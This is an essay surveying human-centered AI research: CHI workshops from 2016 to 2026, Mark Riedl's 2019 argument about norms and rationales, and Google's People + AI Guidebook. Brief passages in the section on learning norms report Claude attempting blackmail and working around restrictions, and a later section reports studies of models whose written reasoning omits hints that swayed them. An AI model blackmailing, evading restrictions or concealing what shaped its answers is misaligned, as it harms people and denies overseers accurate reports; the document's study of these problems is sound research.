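# Human-centered AI in human-computer interaction: Mark Riedl, Google PAIR, Wei Xu and the CHI workshops

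## What human-centered AI means, and the CHI workshops that gathered its researchers

Human-centered AI (HCAI) is the view that designers should build AI around the needs, abilities and values of the people it affects. It comes largely out of human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers, and it took shape around 2019, when several people independently proposed versions of it. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, wrote an essay on machines that understand people and explain themselves. Google published its People + AI Guidebook for product teams, and Wei Xu, who works on human factors, published the article his later frameworks built on. Meanwhile, other researchers were meeting at CHI, the main annual HCI research conference, to work out what their field should contribute to AI. They agreed on a good deal, but never fully on what "human-centered"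 meant.

### From personal computers to machine learning

HCI developed alongside the personal computer. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) writes that the computer systems of the 1980s mostly served experts and often neglected everyone else's needs. The remedy was human-centered design, which Xu traces to Donald Norman's work of 1986. Designers start from users' needs, build a prototype, watch people try it and revise it, usually more than once.

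This process works best when the product behaves consistently. If a dozen people can find the print command in a test, most buyers will probably find it too, because every copy of the program behaves alike. Machine learning removes that assurance, since a learning system gets its behavior from example data and not from rules a programmer wrote. In Xu's comparison of older automation with AI, an elevator follows fixed logic and gives predictable results. A chatbot or an automated vehicle produces probabilistic output that depends on context, may change its behavior as it learns, and can act without anyone's prompting. Designers also can't easily look inside the system to see why it behaves as it does, so when a test user puzzles over an odd result, the designer may have no better idea of where it came from.

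Ben Shneiderman, who has written about user interfaces since the 1980s, wants AI that strengthens people's abilities and leaves them in control. Xu counts him among the critics who fear that treating AI as a teammate would weaken that control. Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher, set out three goals in *How to make AI that's good for people*, a New York Times essay that Google republished: AI should capture more of the depth of human intelligence, it should enhance people rather than replace them, and concern for its effects on people should guide its development at every step.

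### The first workshops, 2016 to 2020

A CHI workshop is a small meeting attached to the conference, for which participants write position papers of a few pages. One workshop, held in San Jose in May 2016, before the burst of 2019, was about machine learning. In their proposal for it, *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016) objected that people usually describe machine learning as algorithms working alone on existing data. That description leaves out the people who gather the data, tune the algorithms and decide what to model.

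Much of their evidence came from interactive machine learning, in which a person keeps adding or correcting training examples until the model does what they want. For example, someone building a musical instrument from a motion sensor records a few gestures with the sounds they should produce, plays the instrument, and adds examples where it goes wrong. These users judged a model partly by the shape of the boundary it drew between categories, and partly by how much particular mistakes bothered them. The standard measure, accuracy on examples the model has not seen, may not reflect either. Users also placed their examples close to the boundary they wanted, which teaches the model efficiently but breaks the usual theoretical assumption that training examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. The two fields therefore differed even in their mathematical assumptions, and Gillies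 and colleagues admitted that they saw no easy way to reconcile the fields' methods of evaluation.

A journal issue with nine papers followed in 2018. In one, Morrison and colleagues worked with clinicians on a system that assesses movement in people with multiple sclerosis. Making the algorithm's decision process more transparent did not do enough to support the clinicians' own decisions. Showing them the context, including the quality of the data, did help. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2018), Fiebrink and Gillies asked, but did not settle, whether a discipline without its own established method was mature, or whether it should deliberately keep its variety of methods.

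CHI 2019, in Glasgow, had two workshops on the subject. For *Workshop on Human-Centered Machine Learning Perspectives*, Ramos (2019) called for papers from practitioners working between machine learning and HCI, much as in 2016. The other, *Where is the Human?* (2019), had a subtitle about bridging the gap between AI and HCI. Its organizers were Kori Inkpen of Microsoft Research, Munmun De Choudhury and Stevie Chancellor of Georgia Tech, Michael Veale of University College London and Eric Baumer of Lehigh University.

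They complained that HCI had been "only a quiet voice" in the debates about AI's social harms. Machine learning researchers had responded to bias and opacity by improving the algorithms mathematically, while many teams went on building systems without involving the people who would use them or feel their effects. They borrowed the example of a doctor, who will not accept a diagnosis just because a neural network produced it. They also quoted Li's essay as a sign that AI researchers had begun to notice the gap.

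The agenda had seven headings. Three were practical: how people can explore a system to find failures that are hard to spot, how to document models and data along with the office routines that keep them under review, and how designers with no training in machine learning can work with it. Two more dealt with combining human and machine judgment and with ensuring that people have a real part in joint decisions. Another brought in critical work from the social sciences. The last, on the different roles people have in AI systems, probably did most to distinguish this agenda from ordinary usability work. HCI had long equated the human with the user, but the people whose records train a model never use it, and neither do many of those it classifies. Chancellor later used airport face recognition as an example in *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*. The traveler and the customs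 agent are users in the old sense, but a passer-by whom the camera happens to recognize and the people whose photographs trained the system are not.

Participants sent papers of two to four pages, which the organizers grouped under modeling and design, explainability and experimentation, AI in the real world, and ethics. Jenn Wortman Vaughan gave the keynote, on making machine learning intelligible throughout its lifecycle. Participants spent the rest of the day on one-minute introductions, brainstorming and breakout groups.

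The workshop at CHI 2020 narrowed the subject to fairness. Computer scientists had by then proposed many statistical definitions of a fair algorithm, but the Fair & Responsible AI Workshop's *Human-Centered Approach to Fair & Responsible AI* (2020) argued that a system which satisfies one of them may still treat people unfairly once an organization uses it. Existing fairness toolkits served the people who write algorithms, and existing guidelines for human-AI interaction mainly concerned usability. The organizers wanted guidelines on fairness that designers could use. The workshop met online on April 26 because of COVID-19. Inkpen returned as co-author of a paper on how bias spreads when people and AI systems work together. Another paper, by Bhavya Ghai and colleagues, measured the social biases of crowd workers, whom researchers often pay to label data.

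### Explanation, regulation and the machine learning side

The longest-running series began in 2021 and deals with explainable AI, meaning methods that give people reasons for a system's output. The idea came from *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), in which Upol Ehsan and Riedl argued that designers need to ask who the human is, what they value and what social setting they are in before deciding what to explain. *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2021) set the first workshop the task of turning this idea into usable frameworks, guidelines and evaluation methods. Riedl was one of the workshop's eight organizers.

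The organizers counted more than 220 participants from over 18 countries and more than 110 submissions across the first two meetings. Participants also grew more skeptical of explainable AI. In 2022 they considered how a company might use explanations as dark patterns, designs that manipulate people, for instance by making a doubtful recommendation look well-founded. The 2023 organizers asked how to build explanations that resist such use and whether the group should start its own conference, though it has stayed at CHI. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2024) asked whether opening the black box was still a realistic goal for large language models. Riedl helped organize that fourth meeting but not the two since.

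A separate group worked on responsible AI, companies' common name for work on AI's risks. It met at CHI in 2023 and 2024 as a special interest group, which is an open discussion session. The HCR-AI Special Interest Group's *Human-Centered Responsible AI* page lists 16 organizers for each year, 12 of whom appear in both lists. In 2023 the organizers wanted to map research trends across communities that use different words for similar problems. The 2024 session was about the EU's AI Act and generative AI. Its paper, *Implications of Regulations on the Use of AI and Generative AI* (2024), repeats the fairness workshop's 2020 criticism that toolkits offer technical fixes for problems that are partly social. It cites interviews and studies of practitioners, including work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that people in industry need help seeing their work through a "responsible lens", building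 prototypes responsibly, and evaluating an application at several stages.

In 2016, Gillies and colleagues expected mostly HCI researchers at CHI, so they hoped for a follow-up at a machine learning conference. NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, hosted workshops on human-centered AI in 2021 and 2022. The 2022 workshop had six keynotes and eight panels, on subjects from explanation to the labor of preparing data. Several organizers came from the CHI groups: Michael Muller of IBM from the special interest group, Hal Daumé from the explainability workshops, and Q. Vera Liao from both.

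### Two maps of the field

Tahaei, Constantinides and Quercia (2023) surveyed published work in *Toward Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2022 they searched the CHI proceedings for "responsible AI" and "human-centered AI", including versions with "artificial intelligence" spelled out, and found 34 full papers. They dropped one that contained none of the phrases, and six that designed or evaluated an AI system in a human-centered way without discussing responsible AI at any length. Of the remaining 27, two were from 2020, eight from 2021 and 17 from 2022. They added 19 software toolkits from a public list of open-source projects, 14 of them from industry, and sorted the papers and toolkits by theme. Explainability was the most common theme, with 22 papers and toolkits, followed by fairness (18), privacy (12), security, and human flourishing (their term for people's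 well-being).

The yearly counts fit the 2019 complaint about a quiet voice only loosely. Tahaei and colleagues call the growth exponential, but three data points are weak evidence for that. A keyword search also misses work that doesn't use the label, so it would have missed most of the interactive machine learning work of 2016.

One of the 27 papers found that explanations did not make the joint decisions of people and AI any more accurate. Other researchers found that people's ideas of fairness may not carry over from one country, age group or gender to another. That is a problem because, of the papers that gave a location, nine named the United States, one named France and only six listed other countries as well. Explanation can also conflict with privacy. If a system blurs photographs to protect the people in them, an explanation of how it classified a photograph may reveal who they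 are. The toolkits were all Python libraries, which would be no use to someone refused a loan by an algorithm. Tahaei and colleagues concluded that the field lacked tools for lay people to audit AI.

They soon repeated the survey on a larger scale. For *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*, Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) added "ethical AI" to the search and included three more conferences: CSCW, on computer-supported cooperative work, and AIES and FAccT, two newer ones on AI and ethics. They found 228 records, kept 190 full papers, and excluded 26 after reading them. Of the remaining 164, 68 came from CHI and 85 used qualitative methods such as interviews. Governance, which had not been a theme in the first survey, was now one of the three largest, along with fairness and explainability, in good part because AIES and FAccT publish so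 much on it. Privacy, security and human flourishing got less attention, although earlier research suggests that average users may care more about their safety and privacy than about fairness.

Tara Capel and Margot Brereton drew their own map for CHI 2023, with "human-centered AI" as the main search term. As Tahaei and colleagues report it, they arrived at four themes:

- explainable and interpretable AI
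- human-centered approaches to designing and evaluating AI
- human-AI teaming
- ethical AI

Most of what Tahaei and colleagues divide into fairness, privacy, security and governance would fit under the last of these. Teaming and design methods have no themes of their own in the larger survey. The surveys differ because of their search terms, since researchers who write "responsible AI" mostly worry about harm, while those who write "human-centered AI" often want a better working partner. Teaming is therefore a main branch of HCAI research, though it rests on an idea that Shneiderman considers a threat to human control.

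### A community without a definition

The meetings built a community. The same people attended different meetings over several years, and a newcomer in 2023 could find a group of colleagues, a yearly workshop and two literature surveys, none of which existed in 2015. The meetings also established a list of topics. The 2019 agenda included explanation, fairness, shared decisions and the people affected by AI who never use it, and these topics recur with small changes in nearly every later call for papers.

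The organizers of the NeurIPS workshop (2022) wrote that there was "no consensus definition" of human-centered AI and offered four principles that people commonly have in mind: AI should be reliable, safe and trustworthy; be relatively free from bias and not reinforce inequality; empower people by supporting their creativity; and suit the particular people who will use it. They also observed that researchers on these topics worked in many disconnected groups. Colleagues kept asking Chancellor whether interviews, data about people, or a critique by someone who never builds anything counted as human-centered machine learning. She found that existing definitions were based on values such as fairness, methods such as interviewing, or fields of application such as health. She proposed instead a set of practices that gives human and social concerns as much weight as technical innovation.

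The NeurIPS principles describe a finished system, while Chancellor's definition describes how people work when they build one. If one team built a reliable and unbiased product without speaking to a single user, it would have made human-centered AI according to the NeurIPS principles. Under Chancellor's definition, a team that interviewed hundreds of people but shipped something unsafe would be more likely to qualify.

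Some researchers doubt that one definition is needed. Ehsan and Riedl raised this question about explainable AI in a NeurIPS poster, and the 2023 workshop on explanation started from the theory that different social groups may reasonably understand the same technology in different ways. A research community probably doesn't need a single definition, since a strict one in 2019 would have shut out people who had something to add. The lack of one does more harm outside research, where a company can call almost any product human-centered if nobody has said what would disqualify it. The 2023 organizers listed "ethics washing", or talking about ethics for show, among their worries.

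### CHI in 2025 and 2026

At CHI 2025 in Yokohama, the explainability series turned to language models and public uses of AI. *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) included civic participation, benchmarks for language models, hallucinated explanations and responsible AI audits in its program. A special interest group on "bidirectional alignment" also met there. The group studies both how to make AI follow human values, which is the usual meaning of alignment, and how people adapt to AI.

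A year later, 34 of the 69 workshops on the CHI 2026 list had AI or language models in their titles. None of the 69 titles contained the exact phrase "human-centered AI". The subject had split into narrower ones, among them red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), consent, children's use of chatbots, public procurement and the environmental cost of AI. The alignment group returned with a full workshop, whose organizers included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

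Agents account for much of the change. An agent plans several steps and carries them out with other software, so an explanation of one output covers only a small part of what it does. Ehsan organized the sixth explainability workshop on this problem with Amal Alabdulkarim, Kenneth Holstein, Min Kyung Lee, Andreas Riener and Justin Weisz. Users need to know what chain of actions an agent could set off and what the risks are, and the organizers concede that this is hard to provide even with their own expanded frameworks. Another 2026 workshop dealt with offices where several agents work behind one interface and employees can no longer tell which agent caused a given result.

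The workshop on human oversight, AI CHAOS!, comes closest to the question of the 2019 workshop, and Chancellor is an organizer of both. The concern in 2019 was that people had no place in the design of AI. The EU's AI Act now gives them a role in its operation by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, and researchers have to find out whether people can provide it. The AI CHAOS! organizers start from the lack of well-defined methods for this oversight, and they warn that designing it badly creates an illusion of safety while hiding who is accountable. The CHI meeting was the workshop's second; the organizers had planned the first for another conference, ACM's Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI 2026).

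Some results from the same conference are discouraging. The University of Minnesota's *CS&E Excels at 2026 ACM SIGCHI Conference with 13 Accepted Papers* (2026) describes PaperTrail, a system that Anna Martin-Boyle and colleagues built to help scholars check answers from a language model. It breaks the answer and the source papers into separate claims and shows which of the answer's claims the sources support. Scholars who used it became more skeptical of the model but relied on it as much as before. In an experiment with 32 people, Xianhao Carton Liu and colleagues compared two ways of showing AI advice during a timed search for targets in a building. An overlay on the real scene led to more misplaced reliance on the AI than a flat map did, mostly because people trusted the AI too much. Both are single studies of particular tasks. Still, people who doubt a system but follow it anyway provide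 little protection against its errors, and in PaperTrail's case better information alone did not change that behavior.

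## Mark Riedl's 2019 account: machines that understand people and explain themselves

Mark Riedl came to human-centered AI from research on storytelling. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016), he proposed "machine enculturation", or teaching a society's values to machines, and saw stories as a practical way to start. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019), a short essay, made this part of a wider argument about what machines need to deal with people who know nothing about AI. He posted it as a preprint that January, and the journal *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies* published it the same year.

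Riedl's argument starts from theory of mind, the ability to guess what another agent believes, wants and will do. People routinely use it on one another, but Riedl thinks it fails with machines, because a learning system does not solve problems the way people do and may reach a strange solution even when it is working as intended. Machines also have trouble understanding people, because they did not grow up in a society and so lack the beliefs and customs that people draw on, mostly without noticing, to interpret each other.

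Riedl concluded that a human-centered system needs to understand people's social and cultural norms and be able to help non-experts understand it. It does not have to think like a human. Some researchers were already using "human-centered AI" to mean AI that is fair, transparent and accountable. Riedl thought that many of these qualities could be derived from his two capacities, though he allowed that he might have missed others.

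### The robot that robs a pharmacy

In a commonsense goal failure, an agent carries out a request but breaks a condition that nobody stated. Riedl gives the example of a robot that a sick person sends to pick up a prescription drug as quickly as possible. The robot walks behind the pharmacy counter, takes the drug and comes home. This is the fastest and cheapest way to do the errand, but it is also robbery. People leave such conditions unstated because other people already know them, and Riedl faults the human operator rather than the machine.

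Nobody could write all the conditions down, since a society has many more rules than laws. Databases of common sense that researchers had built, such as Cyc and ConceptNet, were incomplete. Knowledge of procedures was especially scarce, such as the fact that a waiter doesn't bring the bill until a customer asks for it. Stories contain many procedures, because people who write about a restaurant or a wedding include what normally happens and in what order.

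Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, turned this observation into a method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most total reward. They merge a set of stories about the same task into a plot graph, which records the events, their required order, and which events never occur together. Merging filters out many of the storytellers' omissions and mistakes. They then expand the graph into a tree of every story it permits, and reward the agent whenever it reaches an event that continues one of those stories. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree, so it can't keep collecting the same reward by walking in and out of a building.

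An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step, and theft takes 6 steps while purchase takes 9. Theft then scores -6 and purchase -9, so the robot steals. Now suppose the stories contain four events (seeing a doctor, withdrawing money, entering the pharmacy and paying) and the robot earns 2 points for each one it matches. Theft matches only entering the pharmacy and scores -6 + 2 = -4. Purchase matches all four and scores -9 + 8 = -1, so the robot pays, although it has no concept of stealing. The reward must be large enough, however. At half a point per event, theft would score -5.5 and purchase -7, and the robot would steal again.

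Harrison and Riedl had no general way to choose this number. For their experiment in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town, they chose 10 points per event, scaled by the share of stories that include the event, and -1 for everything else. A medical examination failed to produce a prescription a quarter of the time. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent had learned to get a prescription, withdraw money and buy the strong drug. If the first examination failed, it tried a second doctor, and if that also failed, it bought a weaker drug that needed no prescription. It did not steal in any of these cases.

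Riedl's essay describes this agent as learning from written stories, but he and Harrison had built the plot graph for Pharmacy World by hand. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of reward can steer an agent away from theft, but not that a program can learn the norm against theft from what people write. Their next system, Quixote, did start with stories by crowd workers. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) gave it accounts of a bank robbery to train a simulated robber, teller and police force to act out a robbery. The method teaches whatever the stories contain. Riedl relies on most stories being examples of good behavior, which is probably true of stories about pharmacies, but somebody still has to choose the stories.

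### Learning norms from text today

Language models have largely removed the shortage of procedural knowledge that Riedl described. They learn from vast amounts of text, including stories. A current model planning the pharmacy errand would normally include paying, without anyone drawing a plot graph. The same text also contains bad examples. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced the model's blackmail attempts to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company says newer models no longer behave this way.

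Knowing a norm may not be enough to make a model follow it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, even though its training text is full of norms about respecting them. The agent in Pharmacy World, by contrast, had no concept of theft, but its reward made paying the better choice. Developers still have to train a language model to act on norms it can discuss at length.

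### Remedy and rationales

Even a well-behaved agent will sometimes surprise its user, who will want to know why. Most research on explanation at the time served experts who wanted to debug a model, for instance by masking parts of its data to see how its performance changed. Riedl argued that non-experts are more likely to want remedy, meaning a way to correct a failure or seek compensation for it. They therefore need to know roughly what went wrong, since a broken sensor needs repair but a bias in the training data is a matter for the manufacturer. If the agent was right and only seemed wrong, an explanation may be the only remedy the user needs.

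A literal account of the computation rarely helps. For an agent that learned by reinforcement, it would amount to saying that this action had tended to earn the most reward in similar situations. Riedl preferred rationales, which explain an action after the fact, in human terms, and make it plausible without describing the computation behind it. People often give rationales too. They don't know which neurons fired when they chose a route to work, but they can give a reason for the choice, and listeners find it informative without taking it as a description of what happened in the brain.

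Ehsan, Tambwekar, Riedl and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, built a rationale generator for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river with floating logs. Sixty people played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move so they could explain it aloud, and software transcribed their words. The researchers used the resulting set of more than 2,000 game situations with matching explanations to train a neural network of the type that translates between languages. Here, the network's input was a coded description of the board and the frog's position, last move and remaining lives.

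They trained two versions of the generator. The focused-view version received only a seven-by-seven-square window around the frog, which is all a game-playing agent needs to play well, while the complete-view version received the whole screen. For the same move to the right, the focused-view version produced the explanation that there were cars to the left and in front, and the complete-view version produced the explanation that a more central position would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

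### What the user studies measured

In the first study, 128 people in two equal groups watched five videos, each showing a single move with three rationales. One rationale came from the generator (the focused version for one group, the complete version for the other). Another was picked at random from the players' explanations, and the third was the human explanation that three researchers had agreed was best for that move. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each rationale gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human, justified the action, and helped them understand it. The generated rationales scored higher than the random ones on all four measures but lower than the best human ones. Random explanations are a weak baseline, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge, so outscoring them mainly shows that the generator doesn't produce nonsense.

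In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions directly. The complete view gave 48 participants more confidence in the agent, while the focused view did so for 15. Participants also preferred the complete view when a companion robot had just made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). They liked the detail and the impression that the agent was planning ahead, even when the grammar was worse.

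Riedl took these studies to show that rationales promote trust, rapport, familiarity and comfort in non-experts who operate autonomous systems and robots, which goes further than the evidence. The participants watched videos rather than operating a system, encountered it only once, and could not question its rationales. Human players, not an agent, chose the moves in the videos, so the studies could measure how much people liked the explanations but not whether the explanations matched an agent's reasoning.

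### Trust without accuracy

The main objection to rationales is that users may trust a system because of them even when they don't accurately describe its computation. In the preprint of his essay, Riedl writes that rationales promote trust "despite being true reflections of the internal processes" of the system. A "not" is evidently missing before "being", since "despite" makes no sense without it and Ehsan and colleagues define rationales as explanations that do not necessarily reveal the true decision process. Riedl raises the objection himself in two open questions, asking when it is appropriate to put one black box on top of another and how incorrect rationales affect people's trust.

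The second Frogger study makes the problem look worse than he suggested. *Human-centered Explainable AI*, the 2020 paper behind the workshop series on explanation, describes the focused view as an accurate reflection of what the agent considers, whereas the complete view can draw on parts of the screen that the agent ignores. Participants had more confidence in the complete view, the less accurate of the two, by about three to one. One of them liked it because it let them "understand the full reasoning behind the movements". If the frog drowns because of a log outside the agent's window, a complete-view rationale might mention the log. The user would then look for a mistake in the agent's planning, when the fault is that the agent can't see that far.

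The comparison with human rationales also has a weakness. People can accept each other's reasons because they have similar minds and can often tell when a reason is unlikely. Riedl's argument begins with the failure of this ability when people deal with machines, yet a rationale that sounds human encourages them to rely on that ability anyway. His best reply is probably the first capacity, understanding people. If an agent has learned human procedures, it will behave more as people expect, and they will misread it less often.

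In their later work, Ehsan and Riedl put less emphasis on winning acceptance. *Human-centered Explainable AI* concedes that rationale generation sacrifices an accurate view of the decision for speed. It gives the example of a hospital system that decides the order in which radiologists see cases. A mistake there could leave an emergency patient waiting, so an explanation that prompts reasonable doubt may be more useful than one that reassures. This is close to the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches a system's reliability for the task.

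Four years later, Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, described asking ChatGPT to summarize one of their papers. It made up the authors' names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two, an error Ehsan almost missed. They doubted that opening the black box would help most users of such a system, even if it were possible. They considered an explanation good if the user can act on it, which can be possible without access to the model's internals. For example, software can break a question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check. If the model gets those wrong, the user has a reason to distrust its original answer.

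This is a good reply, but it is a better argument for probing a system than for rationales. A probe tests what the system does, so the result is useful whatever went on inside. Users have nothing to check in a rationale, and may well fix the wrong thing if they act on a false one.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can omit what influenced the answer, even though the same model produces both and one might expect it to be more faithful than a rationale from a separate network. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 such open-weight models, which anyone can download. The test inserts a hint into a multiple-choice question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. Over 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It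 was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user (53.9%). Young also cites earlier tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged as few as 25% of such hints and DeepSeek-R1 as few as 39%.

Even the higher figures may overstate how fully the models disclose what influenced them, because the test checks for one known influence and a model that mentions the hint may leave out something else. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the reasoning with the final answer and finds that a model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, which is the part most non-experts read.

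### Do fairness, transparency and accountability follow?

Riedl argues that a system able to reason about social norms could avoid discrimination in situations its developers never anticipated. That may work where a society agrees on what is fair, but a society's norms include its prejudices, and Riedl notes that people's biases show in what they write. If the banks in a town have always refused loans to one neighborhood, a system that learned the local lending customs perfectly would refuse them too. Someone still has to decide which norms the system should follow, however well it understands them.

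The claim is weaker for transparency, which Riedl defines as giving users some access to the datasets and workflows inside a system. A rationale doesn't give users that access. Ehsan and Riedl later gave the example of a face recognition system that misclassified women of color more often than other people. It did so because of who appeared in the training data, which users can learn only if the developers disclose it. Chancellor's practice-based definition, in *Toward Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, fits this case better because disclosure is up to the developers.

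He claims less about accountability, only that an explanation may be the first step toward remedy. That seems right if the explanation is accurate, but the later steps depend on people and institutions. After the robbery, the customer and the pharmacist would learn what happened from a good explanation, but it would not determine who pays for the drug. By Riedl's reasoning, the fault lies with the operator, here a sick person at home who forgot to mention paying. The pharmacist might reasonably prefer to bill the manufacturer.

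## Google's People + AI Guidebook: its advice and how product teams use it

Google wrote the People + AI Guidebook, a public online manual, to help product teams decide what a machine is for, which of its mistakes matter most and how much users should know about it. Riedl's essay is about what a machine should be able to do, but some of the problems he describes begin earlier, with these decisions.

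### The team and three versions of its manual

People + AI Research (PAIR) is the Google team behind the Guidebook. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups, launched the team on July 10, 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new PAIR initiative focuses on the 'human side' of AI* (2017). 9to5Google reported that it started with 12 full-time staff. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023), by the team's leads, Dixon and Terry, placed it within a larger team on responsible AI and described its new research on generative models. The team's undated home page, *We are Designers*, still describes it as a working team at Google.

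Google PAIR published the first version of its *People + AI Guidebook* on May 8, 2019. Its six chapters covered user needs, data, mental models, explanation, feedback and errors, and each came with a worksheet. PAIR wrote it for product managers and for user experience (UX) professionals, who design products and study how people use them. Jess Holbrook, one of its creators, said in Google Design's interview *AI and Design* that a designer should be able to read it in the morning and work differently that afternoon.

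On May 18, 2021, Google PAIR updated the guidebook's chapters and added case studies, a workshop kit and design patterns. Each design pattern gives short advice on one decision, with examples to follow and avoid. According to *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, Google's tutorial for this edition, over a quarter million people read the first edition.

The date of the next version is less clear, but it came out by May 16, 2024. Google's *People-centered AI*, the page for a session at the company's 2024 developer conference, calls the Guidebook "recently updated" and offers advice from it on generative AI. Google for Developers' *Best practices for designing generative AI products* (2024) dates the video of that session to May 16. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduced five new principles in August 2025. They may belong to that update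 or to a later one.

PAIR's recommendations draw on academic research, including the Frogger study of generated rationales, and on dozens of Google's own user studies. Readers can look up the academic work, but Google keeps the details of its own studies private, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is for much of the advice.

### Does the product need AI?

*User Needs*, the opening chapter of Google PAIR's guidebook, starts from what people want. It uses the example of RUN, an imaginary running app whose users might want more varied routes so that they don't get bored and quit. The team talks to such users, maps how they do the task now, and looks for steps that AI could improve. PAIR suggests first asking "How might we solve...?" instead of "Can we use AI to...?", and only then asking whether AI has something unique to add.

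A fixed rule often works as well as AI and is easier to build, explain, debug and maintain. AI suits film recommendations, dictation and credit card fraud detection, where the patterns keep changing. It is a poor choice for a Cancel button, which people need to find in the same place every time, and for tasks where the harm from an error far outweighs the usual benefit, as when a navigation app sends a driver off-road to save a few seconds.

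If AI does fit, the team decides whether to automate the task or to augment the person, who keeps doing it with help. PAIR favors automation for work that people find boring or dangerous, or don't know how to do. It favors augmentation for work they enjoy, feel responsible for or can't easily describe to someone else. The same person may want different things on different days. A cook in a hurry might use the rice cooker's automatic setting, then make sushi rice by hand at the weekend. Even after automating a task, the team should almost always let people preview, edit or undo the result.

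Fei-Fei Li wanted AI to enhance people rather than replace them. PAIR asks teams to choose between the two for each task, which is more practical, but its criteria can conflict. For example, automation suits reading hundreds of medical scans because the work is repetitive, but a missed tumor is serious enough to favor leaving the doctor in charge. PAIR has no formula for such cases, but it suggests questions to ask users, such as which duties they would hand to a human assistant.

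### Which mistakes matter more

The team then sets the reward function, the measure of success the system maximizes. In Pharmacy World, the reward function gave points for each step of an errand. PAIR uses the term more loosely, mainly to mean deciding which errors matter most. A model that sorts things into two classes can raise a false alarm (false positive) or miss a real case (false negative). Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it catches.

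Suppose, using invented numbers, that hikers show an app 1,000 photos of plants, 50 of which show poisonous plants. The model scores each photo for how likely the plant is to be poisonous, and the app warns the hiker if the score passes a threshold.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous plants caught | 48 | 35 |
| Poisonous plants missed | 2 | 15 |
| False alarms | 100 | 5 |
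| Precision | 48 of 148 (32%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Recall | 48 of 50 (96%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Photos classified correctly | 898 (90%) | 980 (98%) |

The model is the same in both columns. The high threshold gets more photos right overall but lets 15 poisonous plants through. Even an app that never warned anybody would classify 950 photos correctly. Moving to the low threshold prevents 13 misses and adds 95 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm (95 / 13 = 7.3). The team can't learn from the model how much worse a miss is, because that depends on the user. For the parent of a toddler who eats leaves, a miss may be hundreds of times worse, while a botanist sorting a photo collection may mind the false alarms more.

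The team also needs to know how people react to warnings. At the low threshold, two in three warnings are false, and hikers who notice this may start to ignore them. If they ignore a third of all warnings at random, they act on only 32 of the 48 correct ones, fewer than the 35 they would act on at the high threshold if they trusted every warning. PAIR tells teams to test the balance with users. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, which has its own example of a plant app, adds that users may need to know if the app prioritizes recall, because it will then flag some harmless plants.

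PAIR also asks what would happen to users, their families and society if the system maximized its reward perfectly. Rewarding a search system for taking people to the best page passes this test, but rewarding a system for holding their attention all day may not. PAIR advises teams to agree beforehand on a figure that triggers action, such as checking RUN's model if users reject more than 20% of its suggested playlists and routes.

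This works less well for people who never use the product. PAIR advises teams to look for signs of harm to these people in product feedback and on social media, and to talk to those affected. But the passer-by whom a camera recognizes in Chancellor's airport example may not know the product exists, and so may never complain about it.

### Data, expectations and explanations

Once the team knows what counts as success, it can plan the data. Google's tutorial uses a film app as an example. Viewers want to spend less time finding films they like, so the team needs viewing histories, ratings and reviews, along with labels (the answers the model learns from) such as whether a viewer accepted a suggestion and finished the film. The data should be as messy as what the app will receive in real use. Film reviews should keep their spelling mistakes and emojis, and a plant app should learn from blurry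 phone photos if hikers will take them.

Google PAIR's *Mental Models* covers what users expect. A mental model is a user's picture of how a system works and what it can do, and people tend to base it on how they would do the task themselves. Someone who sorts email by reading it may assume that a program does the same, when it relies partly on the time of day or the message's length. A photo app may find a friend in thousands of pictures but miss those that show her from behind, where a human friend would recognize her.

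PAIR warns against promising "AI magic". Product teams should tell users at the start what the product can't do, and let them try it on something they can undo. If a product talks like a person, the team must make clear that it isn't one, since users may otherwise reveal too much or rely on it too heavily.

Explanations are meant to produce calibrated trust, so they should help users see when to follow the system and when to use their own judgment. If 75% of a plant app's training photos show North American plants and 25% show South American ones, a hiker in Chile would benefit from knowing this. The running app RUN warns evening runners that its routes don't take street lighting into account. PAIR contrasts this with "Be careful on your evening run", which leaves runners unsure what to be careful about.

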